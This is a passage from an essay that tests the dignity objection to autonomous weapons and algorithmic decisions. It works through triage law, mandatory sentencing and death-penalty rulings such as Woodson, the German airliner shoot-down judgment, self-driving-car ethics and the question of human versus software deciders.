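The court struck down the law because authority over the subject belonged to the states, so the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court therefore did not decide whether the content of the rules was acceptable, and it made no finding that triage by general criteria violates anyone's dignity. *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), by the law firm Heuking, notes that restricting doctors' freedom through such rules may in principle be permissible.

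Some doctors nevertheless welcomed the decision for reasons that resemble the dignity objection. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, argues that no statute can settle triage, because each case needs a carefully weighed decision that draws on medical judgement, ethics and humanity. Disabled people had sought the law as protection against this kind of discretion. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), a statement by the national disability council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, warns that disabled people must again fear discrimination in a crisis and that their protection may depend on where they live.

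The duty the court imposed in 2021 still stands, and each of the sixteen states could now enact a similar rule. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners ask the states to agree on uniform protection. An objector who wants to rely on German law therefore has to deal with the 2021 ruling, which required a legislature to limit what doctors may consider when choosing between patients.

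## Mandatory sentences: punishing by rule alone

Germany's constitutional court wanted triage rules partly because doctors might misjudge disabled patients. The US Congress had a similar worry about judges. Until the 1980s, a federal judge could choose almost any prison term up to the legal maximum, so two people who had committed the same crime could receive very different sentences in the same courthouse. In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write sentencing guidelines, which first appeared in 1987, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026).

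### A sentence from a grid

Under the guidelines, a judge describes each case with two numbers. The offence level, from 1 to 43, measures how serious the crime was, and the criminal history category, from I to VI, reflects the defendant's earlier sentences. The judge uses them to find one of 258 cells in a table, according to PolicyRisk, a policy reference site, and the cell usually gives a range of months in prison.

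Suppose a man robs a bank, shows the cashier a gun and later pleads guilty. Robbery starts at level 20. The judge adds 2 levels because he robbed a bank and 5 because of the gun, then subtracts 3 because he promptly accepted responsibility, which leaves 24. He once received a two-year sentence for burglary, which puts him in category II. The cell for level 24 and category II gives 57 to 71 months. Other facts would have led to other cells:

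| Months in prison | Category I: no earlier sentence | Category II: one two-year sentence | Category VI: a long record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 19: no gun, guilty plea | 30–37 | 33–41 | 63–78 |
| Level 24: gun, guilty plea | 51–63 | 57–71 | 100–125 |
| Level 27: gun, convicted at trial | 70–87 | 78–97 | 130–162 |

Until 2005 judges had to stay within the range unless they found something about the case that the Commission had not adequately considered. The Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Booker*. A jury had convicted Freddie Booker on evidence that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine in his bag, for which the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found that he had sold another 566 grams and gave him 30 years. The Court held that a jury must find any fact that raises a binding maximum in this way, and it solved the problem by making the guidelines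 advisory. Its concern was the jury's role, not the dignity of people sentenced by table. Four of the nine justices would have kept the guidelines binding and had juries find the extra facts.

Judges must still calculate the guideline range, and 51.5 per cent of 66,036 cases in the 2025 fiscal year were sentenced within it, up from 42.8 per cent in 2021, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*. Without immigration cases, which make up more than a third of the total, the share would be about 40 per cent. Judges used their general power to vary from the guidelines in 31.2 per cent of cases, mostly to give shorter sentences. They stayed within the range in 75 per cent of cases in southern Georgia and 35 per cent in northern Georgia. This gap shows how much room judges now have, though it doesn't prove that judges in the two districts treat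 similar people differently, because the districts handle different crimes.

Since November 2025 judges have followed two steps instead of three. They calculate the range and then consider the general aims of sentencing set by Congress. Previously they also had to consider the grounds for departure scattered through the guidelines (National Law Review). In April 2026 the Commission voted to delete 26 of the 298 special features of offences that can change a level on the grid, with effect from 1 November, because judges rarely used them (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026).

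The guidelines are a weak example for the critic because judges are free to depart from them. They also mostly govern prison terms. The harshest cells in the sentencing table prescribe life imprisonment, which was the guideline sentence for 808 people in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals in Each Guideline Sentencing Range*. If federal prosecutors seek a death sentence, a jury normally has to weigh the reasons for and against it.

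Minimum sentences fixed by statute come closer to mechanical application. If prosecutors charge the bank robber's gun as a separate crime, the judge must add at least seven years, however sympathetic the case, unless the prosecutors ask for leniency because the robber has helped them. But this rule doesn't decide who lives or dies, so the critic needs one that does, like the rule North Carolina adopted in 1974.

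### The man in the car

In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down death sentences in *Furman v. Georgia* because juries could choose between death and prison without any guidance. North Carolina responded with a law that required a death sentence for every first-degree murder, which included any killing during a robbery.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), James Tyrone Woodson had been drinking heavily when Luby Waxton came to his trailer, hit him in the face and threatened to kill him, to make him sober up and join a robbery. They drove to a convenience store with two other men. Woodson stayed in the car with a rifle while Waxton and Leonard Tucker went inside. The prosecution said Waxton shot the cashier dead at point-blank range, but Waxton said Tucker did it.

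Tucker, who had carried the money out of the store, pleaded guilty to lesser crimes, testified for the prosecution, and received 20 to 30 years. Waxton asked for the same deal, but the prosecutor refused. Woodson, who had never gone into the store, wouldn't plead guilty because he said Waxton had forced him to take part. The jury convicted Waxton and Woodson of first-degree murder, and both received the death sentence that the law required. So the prosecutor had been able to choose who would face that sentence, even though the judge had no choice about imposing it.

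The justices set aside both death sentences by five votes to four. Two of the five thought every death sentence was unconstitutional. The other three, Potter Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens, wrote the plurality opinion, which accepted the death penalty but rejected North Carolina's way of imposing it.

Much of their opinion is about history. Americans had long disliked automatic death sentences, and juries often refused to convict people who were plainly guilty. In Washington, DC, juries convicted in only 12 of 60 trials for first-degree murder between 1953 and early 1960. Tennessee began letting juries choose the punishment in 1838, and by 1963 the rest of the country had replaced its automatic death sentences for murder, except for a few rare offences. The plurality also doubted that North Carolina had removed the discretion that *Furman* condemned. Jurors who wanted to spare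 a defendant could still acquit him, and no court could review their reasons.

The third ground was dignity. The plurality wrote that a process ignoring a person's character, record and circumstances treats everyone guilty of an offence as part of "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The opinion uses the phrase "fundamental respect for humanity", while the Court's official summary uses "respect for human dignity". Both cite a 1958 case that based the ban on cruel and unusual punishments on the dignity of man.

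William Rehnquist, who dissented, thought the history proved little. Verdicts in capital cases had to be unanimous, so one juror could block a conviction that the other eleven wanted. Some supporters of giving juries a choice had hoped that more murderers would be convicted, and after *Furman* ten states had preferred mandatory death sentences to having no death penalty. Rehnquist also noted that the Court had upheld Georgia's death penalty on the same day, even though a Georgia jury could spare a murderer for no reason.

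Rehnquist also rejected the argument for individual consideration. Courts should take special care to establish guilt because death is irreversible, but nobody disputed that this trial had been fair. The plurality accepted that death was not too cruel a punishment for first-degree murder, so he saw no constitutional reason to consider anything else about men who had committed that crime.

The plurality replied that a punishment can be right for some murders without being right for all of them. That reply is convincing in Woodson's case, since the law put him in the same category as the man who fired the gun. But North Carolina could have fixed that with a better rule, such as one exempting anyone who neither killed nor meant to kill. The reply therefore leaves open whether the law was wrong because it was crude or because no rule should decide such a punishment.

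The ruling saved Woodson and 120 other people on death row, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. He left prison in 1993 and later managed the kitchen at a mission in Raleigh and preached to prisoners.

### Rulings in other countries

India's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Mithu v. State of Punjab* (1983), when it struck down a law that required death for anyone who committed murder while serving a life sentence. The American plurality had left that kind of case open, which Rehnquist had criticized as inconsistent. The US Supreme Court rejected such laws too in 1987.

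The Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, decided *Reyes v. The Queen* in 2002. Patrick Reyes had shot two neighbours in Belize after a dispute over a fence, and the law required a death sentence because he had used a gun. The judges held that a court denies an offender's basic humanity if it won't let him argue, before sentence, that death would be disproportionate.

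Kenya's Supreme Court relied partly on dignity when it ended the mandatory death sentence for murder in *Muruatetu* (2017), though in 2021 it said the ruling did not automatically cover other crimes. Malaysia's parliament ended mandatory death sentences, and since July 2023 judges there have been able to impose a long prison term instead. But Singapore's highest court upheld a mandatory death sentence for drug trafficking in 2010, and the country still has such sentences, with some exceptions.

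Heyns cites the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Communication No. 806/1998* (2000). A court in Saint Vincent had convicted Eversley Thompson of murdering a four-year-old girl, and the law required a death sentence for every murder. The committee held that executing him would deprive him of life arbitrarily, because nobody had considered whether death was appropriate in his case. The chance of a pardon was not enough, since a government may grant or refuse one for many reasons that a court would not consider. The committee based its finding on the right to life and held that the complaint about cruel and degrading treatment raised no separate issue.

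Five of the sixteen members dissented. Lord Colville pointed out that a murder trial already deals with personal circumstances, because a jury can acquit a defendant who acted in self-defence or reduce the charge if the victim provoked him. David Kretzmer argued, in an opinion that three others signed, that if judges must always be able to choose the sentence, then minimum sentences for rape and drug dealing would also violate the treaty, though many countries accept them.

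Kretzmer thought that a state must consider every request for a pardon in good faith before it carries out a death sentence, but that the treaty did not require a judge to do this. So both sides agreed that someone has to consider the prisoner's circumstances, and on this point they differed only over who must do it and when.

### Heyns's analogy

Heyns calls the mandatory death penalty "an analogous case" to autonomous weapons. In his view, if the death penalty is to exist at all, a judge may impose it only after concluding that no other punishment will do in the particular case. The comparison helps him answer the suspicion that the dignity objection is just a prejudice against machines. In North Carolina, people wrote the law, heard the evidence and pronounced the sentence, and the plurality still found that the process failed to respect the defendants' humanity.

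The rulings also resemble the dignity objection in not depending on a wrong result. The Supreme Court set aside Waxton's death sentence as well as Woodson's, although the evidence suggested that Waxton had planned the robbery and killed the cashier. The UN committee did not ask whether a judge with a free choice would have spared Thompson.

Premise 3 is therefore false of the mandatory death penalty, at least according to these courts. But the critic can drop that example and still rely on speed limits or triage. And the objector can't simply apply the standard in *Woodson* to those other practices, because that standard depends on what punishment is for.

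A court that punishes someone blames him for what he did, so it needs to know whether he was drunk, frightened or acting under a threat. A ventilator is not a reward for good character, and New York's task force deliberately kept the patient's character out of the decision. If a triage officer asked whether Daniel had led a good life, the decision would be more individual but less respectful. Dignity therefore seems to require considering different things in different decisions.

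War also differs from punishment. The law of war allows a soldier to kill an enemy conscript without asking what kind of man he is or whether anyone forced him to fight. Soldiers held to the standard in *Woodson* would violate it in almost every battle. Heyns can reply that someone need only consider whether force is necessary on this occasion. That is a much weaker requirement than his claim that people should be treated according to their own full merits, and he needs the weaker requirement if human soldiers are to comply.

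### When life means prison

The *Woodson* plurality described individual sentencing for other crimes as "simply enlightened policy rather than a constitutional imperative". It thought death differs more from any prison term than a hundred-year term differs from one of a year or two.

Ronald Harmelin, who had no previous felony convictions, received a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the sentence by five votes to four and refused to extend the requirement of individual sentencing beyond the death penalty.

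In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) the Court made an exception for offenders under 18. Kuntrell Jackson, one of the two prisoners, was 14 when he and two other boys went to rob a video shop and one of the others shot the clerk. As in Woodson's case, the law did not let the judge consider his smaller role. The Court held that a judge or jury must be able to consider a young offender's age before sentencing him to life without parole for murder. But in *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) it held that the judge need not make a separate finding that the offender is beyond reform, or explain the sentence on the record.

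American constitutional law therefore lets a rule determine that an adult will die in prison. An objector could say that *Harmelin* was wrong. The reasoning in *Woodson* gives this some support, because a mandatory life sentence also ignores a person's character and circumstances. Accepting that view would require major changes to the law, especially if the objection also covered shorter mandatory terms.

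Germany instead lets a rule fix a life sentence at first, provided that someone later considers whether this particular prisoner still needs to be in prison. Its law normally requires life imprisonment for murder, and in 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this on condition that the prisoner has a real chance of regaining freedom, a condition it based on human dignity. A later review can't help an executed prisoner or someone killed by an autonomous weapon, so the German approach gives the objector a reason to treat killing by rule more strictly than imprisonment by rule.

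### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, apply the lesson of *Woodson* to learned models. They take the ruling to mean that a rule is unacceptable in capital cases if it regularly produces exceptions, meaning defendants whom the rule would condemn to death but the judge would not. They argue that anyone who uses a learned model to decide about a person must take care to rule out the possibility that the model doesn't fit that person. A quick check may be enough for a minor decision, but when the harm would be serious, the decision-maker should start by presuming that the person is an exception.

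Even a very accurate model has exceptions, because engineers usually train and test it for average performance. Some people have a condition that is rare in the training data or live somewhere unlike the place the data came from. The model may also be too simple to represent how the facts interact, or it may lack the one fact that matters, as when a university judges applicants by their degree subject and marks without learning about their years of relevant work. Nobody can list the exceptions beforehand, because anyone who could would correct the model.

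Cen and Raghavan acknowledge that human rules have exceptions too, but they think people who are exceptions to a learned model need special protection because the model may repeat the same mistake about them. If one employer overlooks a good applicant, another may hire her, but if they all use the same program, she may never get an interview. A printed table that every hospital in a state has to follow can repeat mistakes in the same way, so this is a reason to worry about any widely shared rule.

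Their test has three parts: how closely the rule is fitted to the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a fair-minded jury, knowing everything relevant, would sentence a murderer to death. It gives 0.97 for one man and 0.60 for another. A rule that imposes death at 0.50 or above would treat them alike, although the jury is much more likely to spare the second. Raising the cut-off to 0.97 protects the second man. But if the state executed a hundred men with a score of exactly 0.97, and the scores were reliable, it would execute about three men whom the jury would have spared, with no way to identify them.

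Cen and Raghavan connect the right with dignity as recognition, the idea that others should respect what is particular to each person. Someone who invokes the right can demand that the decision-maker take his circumstances seriously enough, given what is at stake. He doesn't have to prove that the model was wrong about him, and he may still lose. His demand is close to the complaint that nobody deliberated about the case, but it doesn't rule out automated decisions.

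### Would a better model satisfy *Woodson*?

North Carolina's law used only the facts that made a killing first-degree murder. A learned model could use hundreds of others, including who fired the gun, who had been drinking and who had threatened whom. It would very probably distinguish Woodson from Waxton. If the law was wrong because it ignored these facts, a model that weighs them properly would remove the objection, and it might weigh them better than a tired or prejudiced jury.

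A model might also solve a problem that has troubled American judges since the 1970s. *Furman* requires some consistency in who receives a death sentence, while *Woodson* requires attention to each person's circumstances, and a jury that is free to show mercy for any reason will not be consistent. Justice Antonin Scalia concluded in 1990 that the Court should stop enforcing *Woodson*, and Justice Harry Blackmun concluded in 1994 that it should abandon the death penalty. A model can consider many personal facts and still give the same answer whenever those facts are the same.

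Later rulings suggest that a longer list of facts would not be enough. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges spare a murderer for only three kinds of reason. Sandra Lockett had waited in the car during a robbery, as Woodson had, and her minor role was not one of the three. The Court held that a defendant facing death must be able to offer anything about her character, record or crime as a reason for a lesser sentence. A model with 300 inputs still has a closed list, and it might leave out the fact that ought to spare a defendant.

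In 1949 the British Home Office, which then advised on mercy for condemned prisoners, told a royal commission that "no simple formula can take account of the innumerable degrees of culpability". Rehnquist quoted this in his *Woodson* dissent to show how hard it is to write standards for capital sentencing. Unlike a simple formula, a modern language model can read whatever a defence lawyer submits, including a circumstance nobody had thought to list, so the problem in *Lockett* no longer rules out every machine. The model might still give an unfamiliar excuse too little weight because its training contained nothing similar, though jurors can also fail to understand lives unlike their own.

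*Woodson* doesn't settle how we should judge a model that weighed every relevant fact well. The plurality wanted someone to consider the defendant's character and circumstances before the state killed him. In 1976 only people could do that, so the justices had no reason to ask whether the defendant was owed a person's attention or just a decision that took account of everything about him.

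## Killing, letting die and imposing risk

Of the practices the critic cites, the mandatory death sentence is the one courts have condemned most firmly, and in it the state kills people on purpose. Doctors who follow triage scores only let patients die, and speed limits only expose everyone to a small risk. An objector might conclude that an autonomous weapon differs from a triage protocol simply because the weapon kills. That would explain why the two seem so different even if nobody considers the individual in either case.

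### Why killing seems worse

A soldier who fatally shoots someone kills him. A hospital lets a patient die if it gives its last ventilator to someone else and the patient dies of an illness he could have survived with it. Imposing a risk on someone means making his death more likely but not certain.

An act that imposes a risk can also be a killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of a poisoner who adds small doses to his victim's meals. The poison has a 20 per cent chance of not working, but if the victim dies, he has killed her. Likewise, if a careful driver hits a pedestrian and he dies, she has killed him, though her driving imposed only a tiny risk beforehand. The officials who set the speed limit are one step further removed from the death, since other people do the driving. Imposing a small risk is usually easier to justify than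 killing because the risk can be in the interest of everyone who bears it, as with Frick's vaccine, though in a large population somebody will still die.

The philosopher Philippa Foot gave the best-known defence of the view that killing is worse than letting die. In one of her cases, rioters will kill five innocent people unless a judge frames another innocent man and has him executed. In another, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and its driver can steer it onto a track where it will kill one. Foot thought the judge must refuse but the driver may turn, although each could save five people by killing one. She argued that the judge is choosing between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver will kill somebody whatever he does and so should kill as few people as possible.

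A doctor who has one ventilator for two patients lets one die but kills neither, so on Foot's view she breaks no duty against killing. A rule that saves the most patients then seems a reasonable guide. A judge who must pass a death sentence cannot use this defence, because the judge is ordering a killing.

James Rachels claimed in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His most famous argument compares two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If he was right, a triage committee needs as good a reason for letting a patient die as a court needs for executing a prisoner.

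Warren Quinn replied that neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the example can't show how much justification each kind of act requires. He thought that overriding a person's right not to be killed takes much more justification than overriding a right to be saved. The objector needs only this difference, which fits the hospital case because the hospital has an excellent reason for letting one patient die.

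The reply leaves some doubt. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan tried to say exactly where the boundary between killing and letting die lies. On the last page, he found it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole extra life lost if two people die instead of one.

### Double effect

Foot's distinction concerns what a person does, while the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, concerns what the person intends. Under this doctrine, we may sometimes cause a death as a side effect of doing good even though we may not cause the same death as a means to that good.

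The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the usual example of two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians so that their deaths will break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. The doctrine permits only the second bombing, and only if the target is important enough and the pilot does what he can to reduce the deaths.

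Triage and speed limits pass this test. The triage officer who refuses Daniel a ventilator would be glad if Daniel recovered with just an oxygen mask, and nobody who raises a speed limit wants more crashes. Execution does not pass, because an executioner has failed if the prisoner survives.

Critics doubt that we can separate a means from a side effect so neatly. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the first pilot could say he only needs the civilians to look dead until the war ends. Their actual deaths would then be a side effect, which is absurd. To avoid this result, a defender has to count some effects as intended because they are so close to what a person intends, but nobody has found an agreed way to measure closeness. T. M. Scanlon's more basic objection is that a bad intention reveals a fault in how someone reasoned but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

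Heyns relies on something like double effect when he distinguishes self-driving cars from weapons. He imagines a car that could avoid hitting several people by running over one pedestrian on the pavement. He does not say what the car should do, but he regards the pedestrian's death as incidental because the car's designers want it to avoid harm.

The difference is real, but it is a problem for Heyns's claim that an autonomous weapon treats bystanders as objects even more clearly than it does its targets. The army does not want the bystanders to die. If incidental harm is easier to excuse when a car causes it, it should also be easier to excuse when a weapon does, and the targeted fighter would then have a stronger complaint than the bystander. Heyns could answer that the villager dies because an army set out to kill somebody else, whereas the pedestrian dies because people wanted to get to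 work. That answer fails if the weapon's target is an unmanned radar station and the villager is walking past.

### The hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked an aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. Police cleared the city centre while two fighter jets followed him. He made the call, landed and gave himself up.

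With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. The air force first had to watch a suspicious aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. If that failed, pilots could force it off course or fire warning shots. As a last resort, the Minister of Defence or a deputy could order them to shoot it down, but only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and if nothing else would stop it. President Horst Köhler signed the law but urged the constitutional court to review it, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006).

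Six people challenged the state's power to shoot down hijacked planes, arguing that they often flew and might one day be on board. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for them in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), reasoning that passengers on a hijacked plane are trapped and can influence neither the hijackers nor the government. The court said that a state that shoots them down uses their deaths "as a means to save others", and so treats them as objects and denies the value that every human being has.

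The judges rejected the argument that people who board a plane agree to let the state shoot it down, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers will die soon anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long she has left. In any case, nobody on the ground could be sure that the passengers would die. The pilots' association had told the court that even in perfect weather a fighter pilot can learn very little about what is happening inside another aircraft.

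The judges rejected the argument that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it too treated them as things. The state also has a duty to protect the people in the building, but the judges held that it may do so only by means the constitution allows. They did not decide whether citizens might ever have to die to save the state itself, since a hijacking of this kind does not threaten its existence.

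The judges reached a different conclusion for an aircraft with nobody on board, or with only the attackers. Attackers have chosen what they are doing and can turn away or land at any moment. By shooting them down, the state holds them responsible for their choice, which the judges thought consistent with respecting them as persons. They still struck down the power to shoot in these cases, on the separate ground that the federal parliament had no authority to let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency.

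The law gave the decision to a human who would have considered the particular aircraft, and the judges still found that the law violated the passengers' dignity. They objected to the deliberate killing of innocent people, whoever gives the order, so human judgement does not make every killing compatible with dignity.

The exception also counts against Heyns's explanation that a legislature may not decide in advance that a category of people may be killed. Parliament decided about the attackers as early and as generally as it did about the passengers, yet the judges had no dignity objection to the rule for attackers. They added that somebody must assess in each case whether only attackers are on board. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a machine could make that assessment, but its account of the attackers' dignity doesn't depend on who makes the assessment.

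Double effect does not explain the ruling well either. A minister who orders the shot needs the plane to fall, but his plan would work better if the plane were empty. By that test the passengers' deaths are a side effect, like those of civilians near a military target. The judges could reply that firing a missile at a full airliner is too close to killing the passengers for their deaths to count as a side effect. But the doctrine is weakest on this question of closeness, and our moral verdict may shape our sense of what is intended. The psychologist Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

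Foot's judge is a better comparison. He may not execute an innocent man to stop a riot, and the German state may not shoot down innocent passengers to save the people in a tower. The German court limited its reasoning to situations outside war. In war, commanders may lawfully accept some civilian deaths.

### Programming a car in advance

In 2016 the German transport minister asked a group of fourteen people, chaired by the former constitutional court judge Udo Di Fabio, to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibited choosing between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, so a car may not kill one person to save several. But it added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

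The commission reconciled these rules by using the same ex ante reasoning as Frick. When programmers write the software, nobody knows who will be hurt, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest. Like Frick, the commission used vaccination as its example.

An invented example shows how strict this condition is. Suppose that with human drivers, each road user's yearly risk of death is 40 in a million. Program A brakes earlier and lowers the risk to 20 for everybody. Program B also swerves onto the pavement whenever that would save more people, which lowers the risk to 10 for people in cars but raises it to 50 for people on foot. In a town with 900,000 people in cars and 100,000 on foot, A would lead to 20 deaths a year and B to 14. The commission's reasoning supports A and rules out B, although B saves more lives. Another of its rules forbids those who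 create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved, which presumably protects Heyns's pedestrian on the pavement.

The commission's point about timing does not fully explain why the airliner is different, because Parliament also passed the Aviation Security Act before anybody knew who would be on the plane. Suppose an attack would kill 250 people on board and 3,000 in a building, in a country of 80 million where everyone is equally likely to be in either place. Without the power to shoot, each person's risk of dying is about 1 in 25,000. If the air force shoots the plane down over open country, the risk falls to 1 in 320,000. A frequent flyer gains less than an office worker, but she loses nothing if the passengers would die either way.

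Heyns's point about design is more helpful here. If a self-driving car works as its makers hope, it never hits anyone, and it saves lives mostly by braking better. A law that permits shooting down an airliner full of passengers can save people only by killing others. This is a good reason to judge the car and the law differently, but it doesn't count against machine decisions, because the car is the machine and the law relied on a minister and a pilot.

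The commission did identify a difference between a human driver and a program. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later decide that he was not to blame. A programmer needs a general rule beforehand, and the commission doubted that anyone could derive one from such a verdict. The constitutional judges drew a similar line when they left open how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. German law might therefore excuse a desperate person for an act it would never authorise. But this difference is between excuses and rules, and a rule for when human drivers should run someone over would be no more acceptable than the software.

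The commission could not agree on what the car should do if several people are already in immediate danger and it can't save them all. Some members thought it reasonable for the car to save as many as possible, which is very close to what a triage protocol does.

### What the distinction separates

The kind of act and the kind of decision-maker can vary independently:

| | A person decides or follows a rule | Software decides without review |
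|---|---|---|
| Killing | A minister orders a pilot to shoot down an airliner | A weapon selects and attacks a man |
| Letting die | A triage officer refuses a patient because of her colour group | A program refuses a patient because of her score |
| Imposing risk | Officials raise a speed limit | Software raises the limit when traffic thins out |

The difference between killing and letting die separates the first row from the second, but the dignity objection depends on a difference between the columns. If killing is what matters, a hospital may let a program allocate ventilators, and the state may not shoot down the passengers' plane, however carefully a minister thinks about them.

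The objector can still combine the two ideas and say that nobody may kill a person unless a human being has considered the case. This narrower objection rules out autonomous weapons, landmines and the mandatory death sentence in *Woodson*, but not triage, QALYs or speed limits. It therefore avoids most of the consistency argument, because the only practice on the critic's list that it rules out is the mandatory death sentence, which many courts have already condemned.

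The demand for human consideration before a killing applies to landmines as well as computers, and it has to withstand Rachels's argument. If letting someone die needs as strong a justification as killing, the objector can't make that demand for killing and drop it when a score determines who gets the last ventilator.

### One patient's ventilator for another

Ruth could lose her ventilator to another patient under New York's guidelines, though not under the German triage law. If taking it away counts as killing her, New York's guidelines look uncomfortably like the airliner law. But if it counts only as ceasing to save her, the decision is much more like refusing her a ventilator when she arrived.

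Under McMahan's test for such cases, taking away aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining. It counts as letting die if the aid was still in progress and needed more from the person giving it. Someone who pulls away a safety net while a woman is falling towards it kills her, because the net was ready and needed nothing more. A surgeon who cut out a patient's working pacemaker to give it to somebody else would also be killing the patient.

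Switching off Ruth's ventilator is harder to classify. Nurses have to clear her airway and doctors have to adjust the pressure and oxygen, so the hospital seems to let her die when it stops treating her. Yet the machine can run for hours without anyone touching it, and if a nephew switched it off to inherit her house, we would say that he had killed her. The difference may be that the hospital was providing the treatment and the nephew was not. But that justifies treating the cases differently only if the hospital was free to stop, which Ruth's family would dispute.

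Double effect favours the hospital, because the doctors want the ventilator and would be glad if Ruth could breathe without it. The minister could make the same argument about the airliner, but it did not persuade the German judges. Much of their reasoning also applies to Ruth. She cannot escape the decision, she dies so that somebody else may live, and her poor chances do not reduce her dignity.

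Still, a missile kills passengers who were alive and well, whereas Ruth's disease kills her once the treatment ends. Taking her ventilator therefore seems easier to justify than shooting down the plane. It seems harder to justify than never giving her one, because she now depends on it and may have been told it would save her.

Now suppose the hospital fits every ventilator with a timer that stops it after 48 hours unless a computer finds that the patient has improved. Each 48-hour period becomes a separate course of treatment, so the hospital can say that it never takes a ventilator away and only declines to start another course. Israel's Dying Patient Act of 2005 uses a similar idea for terminally ill patients who want to stop treatment. Under the Act, doctors may not switch off a ventilator that runs continuously, but they may decline to restart one that a timer has stopped.

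If the computer sent a stop signal instead, Ruth would die at the same minute and for the same reason. It is hard to believe that using a timer makes the act something milder than killing. Anyone who thinks the stop signal kills her should also think that a nurse who turns the dial by hand kills her.

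## What a human who applies the rule adds

The same thing happens to Ruth whether a nurse or a timer stops her ventilator, but her complaint might be stronger or weaker depending on who or what decided to stop it. One way to find out is to compare cases in which the patients, the shortage and the result are the same and only the decider differs.

### One refusal, four deciders

Daniel lost the only free ventilator to Ruth because a high level of creatinine in his blood raised his score for organ failure. Suppose his kidneys have worked poorly since childhood. The creatinine is then a poor guide to how ill he is tonight, but it still counts against him. Imagine his refusal in four hospitals:

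1. A triage officer works out both scores and may depart from them. She reads about Daniel's kidneys, thinks it over and concludes that Ruth is still more likely to survive.
2. A clerk adds up the points from a printed table and must follow the result.
3. Software adds up the same points from the same table, and nobody looks at the case before Ruth gets the ventilator.
4. A learned model predicts survival more accurately than the table does. It uses hundreds of facts, including Daniel's old kidney tests, and puts his chance of survival at 58 per cent and Ruth's at 64. Nobody reviews this result either.

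As long as the clerk adds correctly, he and the software will turn away the same patients for the same reasons. Anyone who thinks that the third hospital violates Daniel's dignity and the second doesn't must therefore name something else that the clerk provides. There are five candidates:

| | Officer | Clerk | Software, same score | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can make an exception | Yes | No | No | No |
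| Someone answers for the decision | The officer | The clerk for the sum, the committee for the rule | The hospital for the sum, the committee for the rule | Unclear unless the hospital accepts responsibility |
| Daniel can learn the reasons and contest them | In part | Yes | Yes | Only if the designers provide for it |
| A public body wrote the criteria | In part | Yes | Yes | It may have chosen the aim, but it didn't set the weights |
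| The decider knows what death is | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### The officer and the clerk

The power to make an exception is lost when a clerk replaces the officer, before any computer is involved. The clerk may feel sorry for Daniel and know about his kidneys, but he has to ignore them. Daniel can complain that nobody who was able to help him considered the one fact that made the table misleading. The right to be an exception, which Cen and Raghavan defend for learned models, would support his complaint, but the complaint is just as strong against the clerk as against the software.

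People also value discretion for the less admirable reason that they expect it to favour them. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people whether they would rather have a human manager or a computer program judge their job application. Participants thought the program would be more impartial by a large margin (about 0.8 of a standard deviation). Yet 77 per cent chose the manager. One participant complained that a machine "doesn’t take into account my charm", and on average participants expected a better chance of getting the job if the manager judged them.

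In a second experiment, Claudy and colleagues told 369 people that the human decider was biased and the program was not. People chose the human 63 per cent of the time when the bias was in their favour, but only 19 per cent of the time when it was against them. When they didn't know which way the bias went, they chose the program 63 per cent of the time. These were decisions about jobs, loans and university places, so people might choose differently if their lives were at stake. Still, the results suggest that part of what people want from a human decider is the hope of special treatment, which in triage would come at another patient's expense.

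Daniel's kidneys are a better reason for an exception than charm, because they would be relevant whoever he was. A hospital could allow only exceptions of this kind by requiring the officer to write down a medical reason and a second doctor to check it. If there is time, it could offer the same review to patients whom software has turned down.

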